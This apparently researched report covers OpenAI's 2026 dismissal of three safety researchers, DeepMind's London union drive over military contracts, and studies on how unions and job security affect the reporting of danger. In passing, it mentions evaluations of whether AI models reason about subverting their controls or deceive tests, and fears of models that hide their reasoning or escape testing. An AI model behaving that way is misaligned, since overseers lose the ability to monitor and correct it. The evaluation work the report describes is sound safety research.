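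They deny giving The Information its story or sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, and Greenblatt also denies being the leaker. The Information's reporters know who their source was but are unlikely to say.

The two sides also disagree about contact with outside safety groups. Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he had spoken too much to such groups, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. OpenAI's replies are hard to reconcile. Its statement to Forlini did not link the dismissals to METR, but it told NPR, in the report carried by KJZZ, that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests this work was part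 of the case. OpenAI should have records of what it authorised Balesni to discuss and how it told Korbak to deal with METR, but no outsider has seen them.

Balesni and Korbak say that OpenAI's leaders gave the use of disappearing messages on Signal as one reason for the dismissals. A spokeswoman confirmed that the company had not approved Signal, but said its use was not the only reason. Korbak calls the disappearing-message setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. Since the messages are gone, no one can use them to determine whether anyone leaked information.

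Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. She had asked IT to remove it nearly a year earlier, but IT did not, and her phone's mail app mixed the executive's messages with hers. She says that in September she opened a sensitive email by mistake, told the executive immediately and asked IT again to end her access. The spokeswoman later said that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, which leaves unclear what the problem was. Most of Wang's account could be checked against IT requests and access logs, which the company holds.

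Balesni wrote that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. He later sounded less certain, and The Hans India quotes him as partly wishing that the cause had been a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer. The public facts fit that explanation about as well as either side's official account. A worried company could have misread ordinary contact with an auditor without intending to punish a critic.

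### The letter of 8 October

The three set out their case in a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members, Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They published it on 8 October. A research leader had answered it in a memo to staff by 7 October, so OpenAI's leaders had the letter before it was published.

The letter urged OpenAI to keep its recent promise to bring outside safety auditors into the company, and not to use the dismissals as an excuse to drop them. It asked OpenAI to keep its most advanced models open to monitoring and to support open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere. The three researchers also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations.

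According to the memo, OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. Mowshowitz points out that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it, since it could hardly reject open dialogue or its own public commitments. He argues that staff would be convinced that speaking up is safe only by signals that required some sacrifice or were credible for another reason. Agreeing certainly required little of OpenAI. Altman had already promised outside evaluators on 12 September, and the company's support for monitoring did not rule out any particular design. Clear rules on outside contact would have constrained managers as well as staff, but the public statement of 9 October did not mention them.

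### Lawmakers, colleagues and evaluators

On the day the news broke, Representative Greg Casar said, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," and promised to demand transparency from the company, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of the month to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on its models until independent oversight exists. Their party was in the minority in October and could only make requests, but from January Democratic committee chairs in the House will be able to subpoena documents, including the records that neither side has published.

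Former colleagues quickly sided with the researchers. Pamela Mishkin, who had announced the staff coalition in September, wrote that embedded evaluators depend on safety researchers having clear lines of trust with both executives and evaluators. Girish Sastry, also formerly of OpenAI, accused the company of giving vague explanations and waiting for people to forget. According to Mowshowitz, current employees said nothing publicly in the first days. There was no revolt like the one in November 2023.

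METR declined to comment on the dismissals, but OpenAI did not cut ties with it, though the three had feared it would. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other groups, including Apollo Research, which is sending six people for four months. Apollo will study, among other things, whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its controls, which is close to what Balesni and Korbak had been warning about. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project, in which Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI checking how well the company's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour.

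Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic in giving evaluators employee-level access. The letter probably did little to bring about the agreements, since OpenAI said on 9 October that it was already finalising contracts, but it may have made dropping METR more embarrassing.

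The new protocols include one on discussions with employees, so staff who deal with these four groups have some written terms. OpenAI is not known to have published a general rule for contact with other outside researchers, and that was Balesni's situation.

### How an unexplained dismissal silences colleagues

OpenAI's staff know only that the three researchers had talked to evaluators, used Signal, opened an executive's email and criticised the company in public. They do not know which of these OpenAI punished, so a cautious employee may avoid them all. If OpenAI had announced a rule against discussing work in disappearing messages, staff could have turned that setting off and kept talking to METR.

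Under the first section's model, even a small perceived risk of dismissal can keep an engineer silent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she thinks a frank talk with an evaluator has a 1% chance of winning a delay worth $1,000,000 to her, which makes the talk worth $10,000. If dismissal would cost her $800,000, she will speak only if she puts the risk of it below 1.25%. If there is a clear rule and she knows she is following it, she might put the risk at 0.1% and speak. After a colleague's unexplained dismissal, she might put it at 2% and stay silent.

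OpenAI may have proof that one of the three researchers gave away a secret design, but a colleague who has not seen it can't tell whether the dismissal was justified. Even a justified dismissal can therefore reduce reporting of safety concerns as much as an unjustified one. Reporting falls most among employees who deal with evaluators every day, because they have the most conversations that someone might later call a violation.

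Evaluators are also affected, because they have a short time inside a large company and rely on employees to tell them where to look. Wang said she worried that staff would be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on".

There is little direct evidence of a chilling effect, and most of it comes from the three researchers, who say former colleagues told them they were afraid. Current staff may be silent out of fear or out of ordinary discretion about a personnel matter. The dismissals did not silence everyone, since employees were among those who spoke anonymously to Axios seven weeks later. But if a lab makes talking to auditors seem dangerous, more of its staff may talk to the press.

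### The case for strict secrecy

A lab has to punish people who mishandle secrets, whatever their job or motives. A new model design can be worth billions of dollars, and others besides competitors want it. According to The Free Press Journal, news of the Signal chats came weeks after the arrest of a person accused of bugging sensitive discussions in OpenAI's meeting rooms. If safety staff could break the rules without consequence, managers would stop telling them anything, as Joshua Achiam had warned in 2024.

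Secrecy might even improve safety in this case. Balesni and Pachocki both feared a race towards models that nobody can monitor, and a leak of how such a design improves performance would help rivals join that race.

OpenAI also has some reason to keep quiet about individuals. Mowshowitz, who is critical of the company, accepts that legal, ethical and practical obstacles could make it hard for OpenAI to publish its grounds for a dismissal, even if they were good. He adds that Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of being told exactly why he lost his job in 2024 made OpenAI look worse, so the company may have learned to say less.

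These are good reasons to enforce the rules and to protect a former employee's privacy, but they do not explain why OpenAI gave the three researchers themselves nothing in writing. The company could also have told staff which kinds of contact it forbids without describing what anyone had done.

The conflict between secrecy and outside evaluation would remain even with perfect rules. To judge whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted, an evaluator has to ask whether the model also reasons in ways it does not write down, and an honest answer may reveal part of the design. Anthropic, which gave METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems in October, dealt with this by telling employees to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures. Anthropic's researchers therefore know what they can share, but METR may be unable to examine the designs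 that most worried Balesni and Korbak.

### Legal claims the three could bring

As at-will employees, the three would have to show that OpenAI acted for a reason the law forbids.

California's SB 53 looks the most promising. Korbak and Balesni probably count as employees who manage the risks it covers, but it is less clear whether Wang, a programme manager, does. Each would need to have reported a specific catastrophic danger, or a breach of the company's published framework, to someone the statute lists. Balesni's conversation with a senior executive might qualify if he described a danger in OpenAI's own models rather than only proposing an industry agreement. His messages to Greenblatt and Korbak's to METR would not. If one of the three researchers showed that such a report had contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to defend its decision with evidence it has kept private.

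The older section of California's labour code would apply only to a researcher who had reported lawbreaking, for example that the company had released Astra in breach of its own framework. None of the three has publicly described making such a report.

Federal labour law would protect the three researchers only if they had complained together about their own working conditions before they were dismissed. They made the August proposal together, but it was about model design. The October letter does raise a question about working conditions, namely which conduct can get an employee dismissed, but the three wrote it after they had lost their jobs. Current employees who raised the same question together would have a stronger claim.

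No lawsuit by the three researchers had become public by December 2026. They have until around the end of March 2027 to file a charge with the labour board. A private settlement, like those at Google and Amazon, would probably leave OpenAI's reasons untested.

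## The union drive at Google DeepMind in London

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had no union to demand a written explanation on their behalf. By then, staff at Google DeepMind's London office had been trying for more than a year to get a union their employer would have to deal with. They want DeepMind to be the first frontier lab in the world to unionise, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. On 12 November two unions took the case to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the British tribunal that can order an employer to recognise a union. No ballot had taken place by 1 December.

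The organisers mainly want a say over who uses their work, above all the American and Israeli militaries. But British law only requires an unwilling employer to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, so Google would not have to discuss its military contracts even if the union won a large majority in the ballot.

### Petitions and staff meetings

Union organising at Google's British offices began with the redundancies of 2023. The Communication Workers Union (CWU)'s *Google Workers* describes how employees pressed the company to follow the legal minimum, partly through letters with hundreds of signatures. The CWU and a second union, Unite, then campaigned for recognition across Google UK. Unite the Union's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* lists their reasons, including the lay-offs, repeated reorganisations and worries about pay and disciplinary procedures. The Central Arbitration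 Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records a joint application over Google UK, but in May 2026 Google said it still had no recognised union in Britain.

Military work prompted the union drive at DeepMind. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article, dates the drive to February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to build AI weapons. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who later resigned, recalls that London had no movement in 2024, when Google dismissed American staff who had protested against its Israeli cloud contract. She told an interviewer that she wore a hoodie in support of Palestine to the office but did not know what else to do. HR News reports that she considered not returning from maternity leave until a colleague who was leaving for ethical reasons put her in touch with the union organisers. She stayed another year, and in February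 2026 she helped to run a demonstration outside the office with banners such as "No AI in the kill chain".

A software developer at DeepMind told The National that staff had also tried two petitions, each with hundreds of signatures, and that management had ignored both (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026). When employees raised the subject at staff meetings, the developer said, they got "non-answers" written by the communications team.

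Leaders did give one substantive answer. According to an employee quoted by Computer Weekly, they repeatedly told staff that the work was only for administrative purposes. The employee replied that this would still make killing cheaper and more efficient. So the concern had reached the lab's leaders, who either disagreed or did not want to argue about it. Both accounts come from anonymous supporters of the union, and Google says it has consistently listened to people on both sides.

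### The Pentagon agreement of April 2026

More than 600 employees signed an open letter opposing Google's April 2026 agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms.

Google may be unable to enforce the limits in its agreement with the Pentagon. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* cites a report in The Information that the agreement bars the Pentagon from using the models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but gives Google no right to control or veto the government's decisions about use. If officials decided that a weapon had enough human oversight, Google would apparently have to accept their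 judgement.

Andreas Kirsch, who resigned from DeepMind in October over its military work, doubted that the company could control how the military used its technology inside classified systems, according to Glavcom's *Працівники Google заявили про заборону говорити про ризики ШІ*, which cites a BBC interview. Google replied that it checks its military contracts against its principles and acceptable-use rules, but this check happens before signing and Kirsch was worried about how the technology is used afterwards.

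In a statement to Gizmodo, Google said it was proud to support national security and listed logistics, cybersecurity, translation for diplomats, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure as areas of work. It also said AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

The agreement covered technology that many of the London staff worked on. Google builds Gemini with a single AI organisation that includes DeepMind, so an engineer who improves the chatbot also improves what the Pentagon receives.

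### What 98 per cent measured

In early May 2026 the CWU announced that 98% of its members at DeepMind had voted to seek recognition. Only union members had voted, although several headlines described this as a vote by DeepMind's workers to unionise. Fortune (2026) reported that general employees had held no such vote. Google made the same point in its reply and added that it valued constructive dialogue with employees.

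The Communication Workers Union (CWU) published the 98% result without the number of votes. It repeated the figure on 20 May in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), again without the turnout, and wrote only that "unprecedented numbers" of DeepMind staff had joined in recent months. The result could mean 49 votes out of 50 or 490 out of 500. It shows that union members wanted Google to recognise their union, as would be expected, but it doesn't measure support among the rest of the office.

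The CWU's national officer for technology, John Chadfield, wrote to Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google UK, to ask for recognition of the CWU and Unite. The workers had four main demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the American and Israeli militaries
- the return of the pledge against AI for weapons and surveillance
- an independent body to oversee ethics
- a right for each employee to refuse, on moral grounds, to work on a project

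### Google's refusal and the talks

Google turned down the request on 19 May but offered to negotiate through Acas, Britain's state-funded conciliation service. The offer opened a period of 20 working days for talks, which the two sides could agree to extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). Without an extension, the period would have ended in mid-June. The CWU welcomed the offer and said it expected a formal ballot within months.

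By November the unions had given up on a voluntary agreement. Chadfield told WIRED that management had "refused to come to the table" and had left the meetings to human resources and labour relations staff, who treated them as a box-ticking exercise. Tom Hewett, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, said the company had "acted in good faith from the outset" and had communicated openly with employees and the unions throughout.

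Neither side has published a record of the meetings. Chadfield's complaint is partly about who attended. If he is right, the unions spent those months making their case to people with no power over military contracts. Google could fairly answer that labour relations staff normally handle talks about recognition, since recognition would cover pay and hours. The two sides seem to have expected to discuss different subjects.

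### How an employer can be made to recognise a union

The CAC's guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, sets out the rules for applications received on or after 30 October 2026, including the DeepMind application. The procedure has six steps.

1. The union asks the employer in writing for recognition and defines the bargaining unit, the group of workers it wants to bargain for. The employer has 10 working days to reply.
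2. An employer that refuses but offers to negotiate gets another 20 working days. If it proposes help from Acas and the union turns this down, the union loses the right to apply.
3. The union applies to the CAC, which appoints a panel of three. At least 10% of the unit must belong to the union, the employer must have at least 21 workers, and no other union may already bargain for anyone in the unit. Unions that apply jointly must show that they will cooperate. The panel has 10 working days to accept or reject the application but can give itself longer.
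4. The two sides try to agree on the bargaining unit. If they fail, the panel decides.
5. If more than half of the unit are union members, the panel may declare the union recognised without a ballot. Otherwise it orders a ballot, which the union wins with a majority of the votes cast.
6. The employer and the union agree on a procedure for bargaining, or the CAC imposes one that the courts can enforce.

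The unions sent the DeepMind application on 12 November, so the panel's standard period for accepting it would have ended around 26 November. In an email to all British staff, the organisers said they expected a ballot in the coming months.

The law dropped two of the hardest tests for union recognition on 6 April 2026, a month before the unions wrote to Google. The Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026) explains that a union no longer has to show at the start that a majority of the bargaining unit would probably support it. The second test required the votes in favour to equal at least 40% of the whole unit. Unions used to collect petitions to meet the first test. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* was one, and it promised those who signed that Google would never see their names.

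If 500 people in a unit of 1,000 vote and 260 of them vote for the union, the union wins with the votes of 26% of the unit. Under the old rule, it would have needed 400 votes. Two organisers told Steinhorn (*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026) that they hoped more than half the office would vote and that most of those would vote yes. That would be enough in law, but a company that doubts the union's support would probably take the union less seriously after 260 votes than after 700.

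Losing would delay another attempt, because once the CAC has accepted an application, the same union cannot apply again for substantially the same unit for three years. Google may also use this rule to challenge the application early on, since the same unions had already applied over Google UK. The panel would then have to decide whether the CAC had accepted that earlier application and whether the two groups of workers are substantially the same.

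The procedure can be slow. The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, and the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) took until June 2026 to declare, in its *Recognition Decision* (2026), that the union was not entitled to it. But many cases never reach a vote. In the year to March 2026, employers and unions settled 19 cases by agreement, unions won recognition without a ballot in 16, and the CAC held 11 ballots. Google can still reach an agreement with the unions while the case goes on.

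### How many people the union would represent

Reports put the bargaining unit at about 1,000 or 1,200 people. In May, Fortune reported that it covered about 1,000 staff linked to the London office, and the CWU said "over 1,000". WIRED, which saw the November application, put the unit at roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles. The figure of 1,200 comes from Steinhorn, who uses it for both the staff the union would represent and the whole office.

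About 1,000 is the better figure for the size of the unit, because it comes from reporters who had seen the application. An exact count exists or soon will, because Google has to give the CAC a list of everyone who was in the unit on the day the application arrived, and the CAC tells the unions how many names are on it. Later recruits do not count, so Google cannot lower the unions' percentage of support by hiring.

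The difference between the two figures hardly affects the thresholds. The unions need at least 100 members to apply if the unit has 1,000 people, and at least 120 if it has 1,200. To win without a ballot, they would need more than 500 members in the first case and more than 600 in the second.

A dispute about who belongs in the unit could matter much more. Google might argue for a larger group, perhaps one that includes staff who have never worked on Gemini and have little interest in a union. In the year to March 2026 the CAC had to settle this question in 13 cases, and it accepted the union's proposed unit in nine. If it chooses a different unit for DeepMind, it must check again that the application is valid.

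### The new right to enter workplaces

British unions gained a general right of access to workplaces on 30 October 2026, which lets them recruit and organise, in person or electronically, even where the employer does not recognise them. One of the first results was an agreement that lets a third union, Prospect, talk to Google's staff across the country (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). Prospect's recruiters can now visit Google's King's Cross offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

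The agreement covers about 7,000 people but not DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*, which cites the Guardian. The Guardian expected a separate arrangement at DeepMind because the CWU was already seeking recognition there. Google said it had signed to comply with the new law, and that it already talks to internal groups of employee representatives. The agreement lets Prospect meet employees but gives it no right to bargain for them.

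The more useful changes for DeepMind's organisers apply once the CAC accepts their application. They can then ask for access to the people in the unit without waiting for a ballot. They can also ask the CAC, within five working days, to appoint an independent person to forward their messages to everyone in the unit. The unions pay for this service, which lets them reach employees who have never joined a union or come to a meeting, without Google having to hand over anyone's address. From January 2027 employers will also have to tell staff that they have a right to join a union.

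### What Google would have to bargain over

Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind now argues a union could negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, not over which contracts the company signs or which technologies people work on. In May, Google had told the news agency AFP that it had declined to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The unions' petition at Google UK asked for bargaining on the same three subjects.

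Google is right about which subjects the law can force it to bargain over. But the law also lets it discuss others, and employers and unions often agree on a wider list. Even on the three compulsory subjects, the CAC can make Google follow a bargaining procedure but not accept the union's terms.

Recognition also gives employers some duties beyond the three subjects. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), an employer must inform a recognised union about collective redundancies and transfers of staff to another business, and consult it where appropriate. On request, the employer must do the same for health and safety and for training. The union can also ask for information it needs for bargaining, and the CAC can order the employer to provide it. The union might get figures on salaries and staffing this way, but it would be very unlikely to get a classified contract, which has no obvious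 bearing on pay.

The table compares what the organisers want with what recognition alone would give them. Employees told Steinhorn that they wanted a union in place before companies could claim that AI had made researchers replaceable, although automation is not among the four demands made in May.

| What organisers want | What Google must do after recognition | What only an agreement could add |
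|---|---|---|
| No use by the American and Israeli militaries | Nothing | Ending or limiting the contracts |
| A pledge against weapons and surveillance | Nothing | A written commitment to the union |
| An independent ethics body | Nothing | The body itself, with powers and access to contracts |
| A right to refuse work on moral grounds | Nothing beyond existing law | A term in each employee's contract |
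| A say over automation | Bargain over pay and hours, consult before mass redundancies | A say in what the company automates |

A pledge made in an agreement with the unions could last longer than the one Google made in 2018, because Google would have to face an organised group with regular meetings, and perhaps the means to strike, if it wanted to withdraw the pledge. Collective agreements in Britain are not normally enforceable in court, though, so this protection would depend on the unions' strength. A right to refuse work would be firmer if Google wrote it into individual contracts, because an employee could then sue over a breach.

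The right to refuse is the easiest of the four original demands to grant, because Google could move a few objectors to other projects and keep every military customer. But if hundreds of people refused to work on Gemini, the right would restrict what the company could do, which is probably why organisers want it and why managers would try to define it narrowly.

### The proposal for a research strike

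DeepMind staff in several countries have considered a "research strike", in which they would stop doing work likely to significantly improve core products such as Gemini. They would not have to leave the building or shut anything down. The developer who spoke to The National said members would discuss such a strike if Google ignored their concerns in negotiations.

If researchers went on strike, Gemini would keep answering questions as usual for weeks or months, but its next version would fall behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. That delay could seriously harm Google in such a tight race. Liguori told Steinhorn that labs "cannot afford strikes" because their systems need continuous work, though she added that she was not saying a strike was close.

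The organisers' strongest asset is that DeepMind would struggle to replace them. Steinhorn reports that the company worries a lot about people leaving and has had no lay-offs for years. But this helps a strike only if enough people join. When Google announced the Pentagon agreement, Liguori staged what she called a personal sick-out, using sick leave and holiday to stop working. She was one engineer on an electricity project, so her absence could not delay Gemini. She later said that petitions had not been enough and that staff should have gone on strike in 2026.

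British unions can call strikes without recognition, so the CWU would not have to wait for the CAC. But the law protects strikers only if the union organised the strike after a proper ballot and notice, and if the dispute is mainly about matters such as their terms of employment or the allocation of work. A strike to make Google cancel a Pentagon contract might not meet that last condition.

The courts considered a similar question in 1977, when a broadcasting union threatened to block the BBC's transmission of the FA Cup Final to South Africa in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal stopped the union because its dispute was not about terms of employment. Lord Denning suggested that the union might have won if it had first asked for a contract term allowing its members to refuse such broadcasts. The House of Lords later warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one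 about employment simply by proposing a contract term.

That makes the right to refuse work important, because it concerns what employees themselves must do. The unions could defend a strike over it more easily than one over Google's choice of customers, though Google would no doubt argue that the real dispute was still about the military. DeepMind's staff would need legal advice before taking action, because people who stop doing part of their job without legal protection risk their pay and possibly their jobs.

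### The lifetime clause, in private and in public

While the unions were preparing their application, former employees won concessions over the lifetime non-disparagement clause in DeepMind's British contracts. Kirsch had challenged the clause from inside the company in September, but he says this had no result.

On 21 October Liguori told the BBC that she too had resigned, and that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. She was breaking the clause by saying so. Kirsch published the clause's wording the same day. Current staff in Britain then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause, according to IBTimes UK. On an internal messaging platform, some staff posted an emoji that read "1984", a reference to George Orwell's novel.

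Google then made a concession to departing staff on 30 October and another to new hires on 3 November. A spokesperson said that the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. Staff wanted Google to delete the clause from existing contracts as well, to give them legal certainty. Steinhorn reported that by 1 December the company was looking into this.

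The timing suggests that going public was more effective. Kirsch's private disclosure had produced no visible result in several weeks, whereas Google made its first concession nine days after Liguori spoke to the BBC. Hundreds of employees learned from the interview that they should check their own contracts, which a private disclosure could not have achieved, and the whole office began discussing what had been one scientist's complaint.

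Kirsch's disclosure may still have helped. The spokesperson said only that Google had "recently" changed its terms for new hires. If its lawyers started work on the change before 21 October, the private route deserves some of the credit. Drafts of the new contract would show when they began. Whenever that was, the lawyers would have found it easier to respond quickly because someone had already described the problem to them.

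The same publicity did not change Google's military work. Liguori and Kirsch criticised the clause and the contracts in the same weeks and to much the same audience. Google gave way on the clause, part of which was probably unenforceable, but it kept the Pentagon agreement and told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its policies.

The resignations may also have helped the union. Employees told Steinhorn that managers had at first tried to argue that unions were undemocratic, but had become "timid" since Liguori's interviews. This is the organisers' impression, and a company that expects a ballot also has legal reasons to be careful.

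### Could the same union carry concerns about the model?

Three of the four demands from May are about how AI is used. The compulsory subjects of bargaining don't cover these demands, or concerns about the model itself, such as a fear that it hides its reasoning or could escape from a test. Consultation on health and safety would not help much, because it covers the safety of people at work, not everyone the model might affect.

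Two of the demands could serve both kinds of concern if Google agreed to them. An independent ethics body could examine a dangerous test result as well as a military contract, if its members understood the technology and could see the evidence. A right to refuse work could protect an employee who refused to help train a model that nobody could monitor. The wording of that right would matter, because managers might accept that killing is a moral question but insist that monitoring is a technical one.

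Staff with either kind of concern also share an interest in removing the lifetime clause. The employees who spoke to The Washington Post about it wanted to be able to warn the public about the harms of AI in general, not only its military uses.

If its bargaining unit consists of product-focused roles, the planned union may not include many of the people who know most about dangerous models, including some safety researchers. They could still join the CWU, and British employees may bring a union official to a disciplinary hearing even if their employer recognises no union. OpenAI called its three researchers to separate meetings and dismissed them. In London, a researcher facing a disciplinary hearing could at least have brought someone to ask what the charge was and record the answer.

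A union raising concerns about the model would also have to persuade Google to act before its competitors do, and a union at one company cannot guarantee that the others will follow. It would not have to persuade Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chairman and former chief executive, that the danger is real, since he publicly supported the call in September for AI development to slow down.

The organisers hope to give staff at OpenAI and Anthropic a method they can copy in Britain. One of the DeepMind employees who spoke to Steinhorn thinks that American researchers worry more about human extinction than about military contracts, and that this fear could start a separate union movement. The employee also said that some Anthropic staff were becoming interested in organising, partly because they feared that changes to the company's governance would concentrate power.

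## What other industries show about unions, job security and the reporting of danger

No frontier lab has recognised a union, so nobody can measure how one would affect the reporting of danger there. Mines, factories and airlines have had unions for decades, and economists have compared unionised workplaces with non-unionised ones. They have also studied what happens when a state makes dismissal less costly for workers or riskier for employers. Protected workers generally report more, and in some industries fewer of them get hurt. But Boeing sold an aircraft with a flaw that one of its engineers had asked about, even though its engineers had a strong union.

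### Coal mines with and without a union

A mine that reports few injuries may be safe, or its miners may be afraid to report them. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, separated the two by sorting injuries according to how easily they could go unreported. A mine can't hide a death, and it can seldom hide what she calls a traumatic injury, such as a fracture, burn or amputation. Non-traumatic injuries, such as damage from repeated movements, are much easier to leave out.

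She compared union and non-union mines among 2,635 underground US coal mines between 1993 and 2010, allowing for differences in size, age, productivity, mining method and past penalties. The table shows her main estimates.

| Type of injury | Number in a union mine for every 100 in a similar non-union mine |
|---|---|
| Non-traumatic | 135 |
| All reported injuries | 115 |
| Traumatic, including deaths | 77 |
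| Deaths | 35 |

Unions were associated with more injuries in total but fewer deaths and traumatic injuries. The most natural explanation is that union miners were safer and also reported more of their minor injuries. The estimate for deaths is imprecise because only 353 miners died underground in the whole sample. The true figure could plausibly lie between 17 and 71.

Mines were not assigned unions at random, and Morantz had no data on how experienced or well paid the miners were. If dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, as most earlier researchers believed, her figures understate the benefit. She also looked at mines that gained or lost a union during the period. Deaths were again much lower under a union, but the fall in traumatic injuries was small enough to be due to chance. She gives this test little weight because only 6% of mines changed status, and more than half of those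 were going through a major disruption, such as a new owner or a collapse in production.

The miners' union had unusual powers. Its safety committees could inspect a mine themselves and accompany federal inspectors, and in extreme cases the union's contract let them shut down a dangerous section. In the largest quarter of mines, traumatic injuries were 30% lower in unionized mines, but in the smaller half there was no clear reduction. Small mines may have had too few people to run safety committees.

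The benefit also came late. Studies of the 1970s and 1980s found no improvement in safety at union mines, and in Morantz's data the gap in traumatic injuries became large only at the end of the 1990s. She thinks the most likely reason is that the union needed years to train members to use their rights. One union official told her, "It can take a generation to institutionalize a robust safety culture". A union that won recognition at DeepMind in 2027 would not have that experience.

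### Unions and safety inspectors

Unions also change what regulators do. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers most private workplaces but inspects only a small share of them each year. *Enforcing OSHA* (Weil, 1991) compared union and non-union manufacturers in a single year. Those with a union were much more likely to be inspected and to have a workers' representative accompany the inspector. Inspectors also cited them for more violations, and they paid larger penalties.

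Such a comparison can mislead, because unions may form where conditions are already bad. Sojourner and Yang, in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace Safety Enforcement* (2022), dealt with this by studying close elections. A workplace where the union got 51 votes out of 100 is probably much like one where it got 49, but only the first gets a union. Using data from 1985 onwards, they found that a narrow union win led to more inspections, more inspections with a union representative present, more violations cited and higher penalties.

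This is stronger evidence that unions cause stricter enforcement, although it applies most directly to workplaces where the vote was close. It does not show that workers became safer. In the mines, extra inspection seems to explain only part of the safety benefit. Morantz found that enforcement at union and non-union mines differed least among large mines, where that benefit was greatest.

### When losing a job costs less

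Researchers can use unemployment benefits to study fear of dismissal separately from unions. When a state raises benefits, a worker who loses her job for complaining loses less money (L falls in the first section's model), but her complaint is no more likely to succeed (p stays the same).

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that workers sent more safety complaints to OSHA after large increases in these benefits. The agency also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated in firms with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation was more likely. Another version of the paper, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%.

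That figure is an extrapolation, since no state has such a law. It also concerns complaints to a regulator, and workers who complain to a manager may behave differently. A frontier researcher would hardly notice a change in unemployment benefit, because California has long paid at most $450 a week, which is tiny compared with the shares OpenAI gives its staff. The study supports the claim that people speak up more when dismissal costs them less, but to have a similar effect a lab would have to change something much larger, such as how it treats unvested shares.

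For *The relationship between job insecurity and accident under-reporting*, Probst, Barbaranelli and Petitta surveyed 786 employees of 24 American organisations and 563 employees of 20 Italian ones, all in sectors where safety is crucial, according to the summary *Job insecurity and accident under-reporting*. Each person stated how many accidents they had in the past year and how many they reported to the company. The two numbers were close among people who felt secure in their jobs. In both countries, the share of accidents that went unreported rose with job insecurity.

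Insecure workers also had more accidents, so a company may hear least from the people in most danger. The survey can't prove that insecurity caused the underreporting, because a badly run workplace might cause both. It also relies on workers' memories of their own accidents. But the result agrees with the study of unemployment benefits, which used a different method and official records.

Fear of dismissal is often realistic. In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos studied up to 1,168 people who had sued companies for defrauding the American government. According to their lawsuits, more than a third had been dismissed, and only 6% of cases had led to an internal investigation. People whose employers dealt with the problem had less reason to sue, so these figures exaggerate how badly companies treat the average person who speaks up.

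### Laws against retaliatory dismissal

From the 1970s onwards, courts in most American states created an exception to at-will employment that let workers sue employers who fired them for acting in line with established public policy, for example by claiming compensation for an injury or, later, by reporting a breach of the law. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) compared how injuries changed in states that adopted the exception and in states that had not yet done so.

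Serious injuries fell by 11% to 13%. The researchers measured them by counting the inspections OSHA had to make after a death or after three or more workers went to hospital. They got almost the same result using separate records of workplace deaths, and calculated that the exception explains about 14% of the fall in the national rate of fatal injuries between 1980 and 1994.

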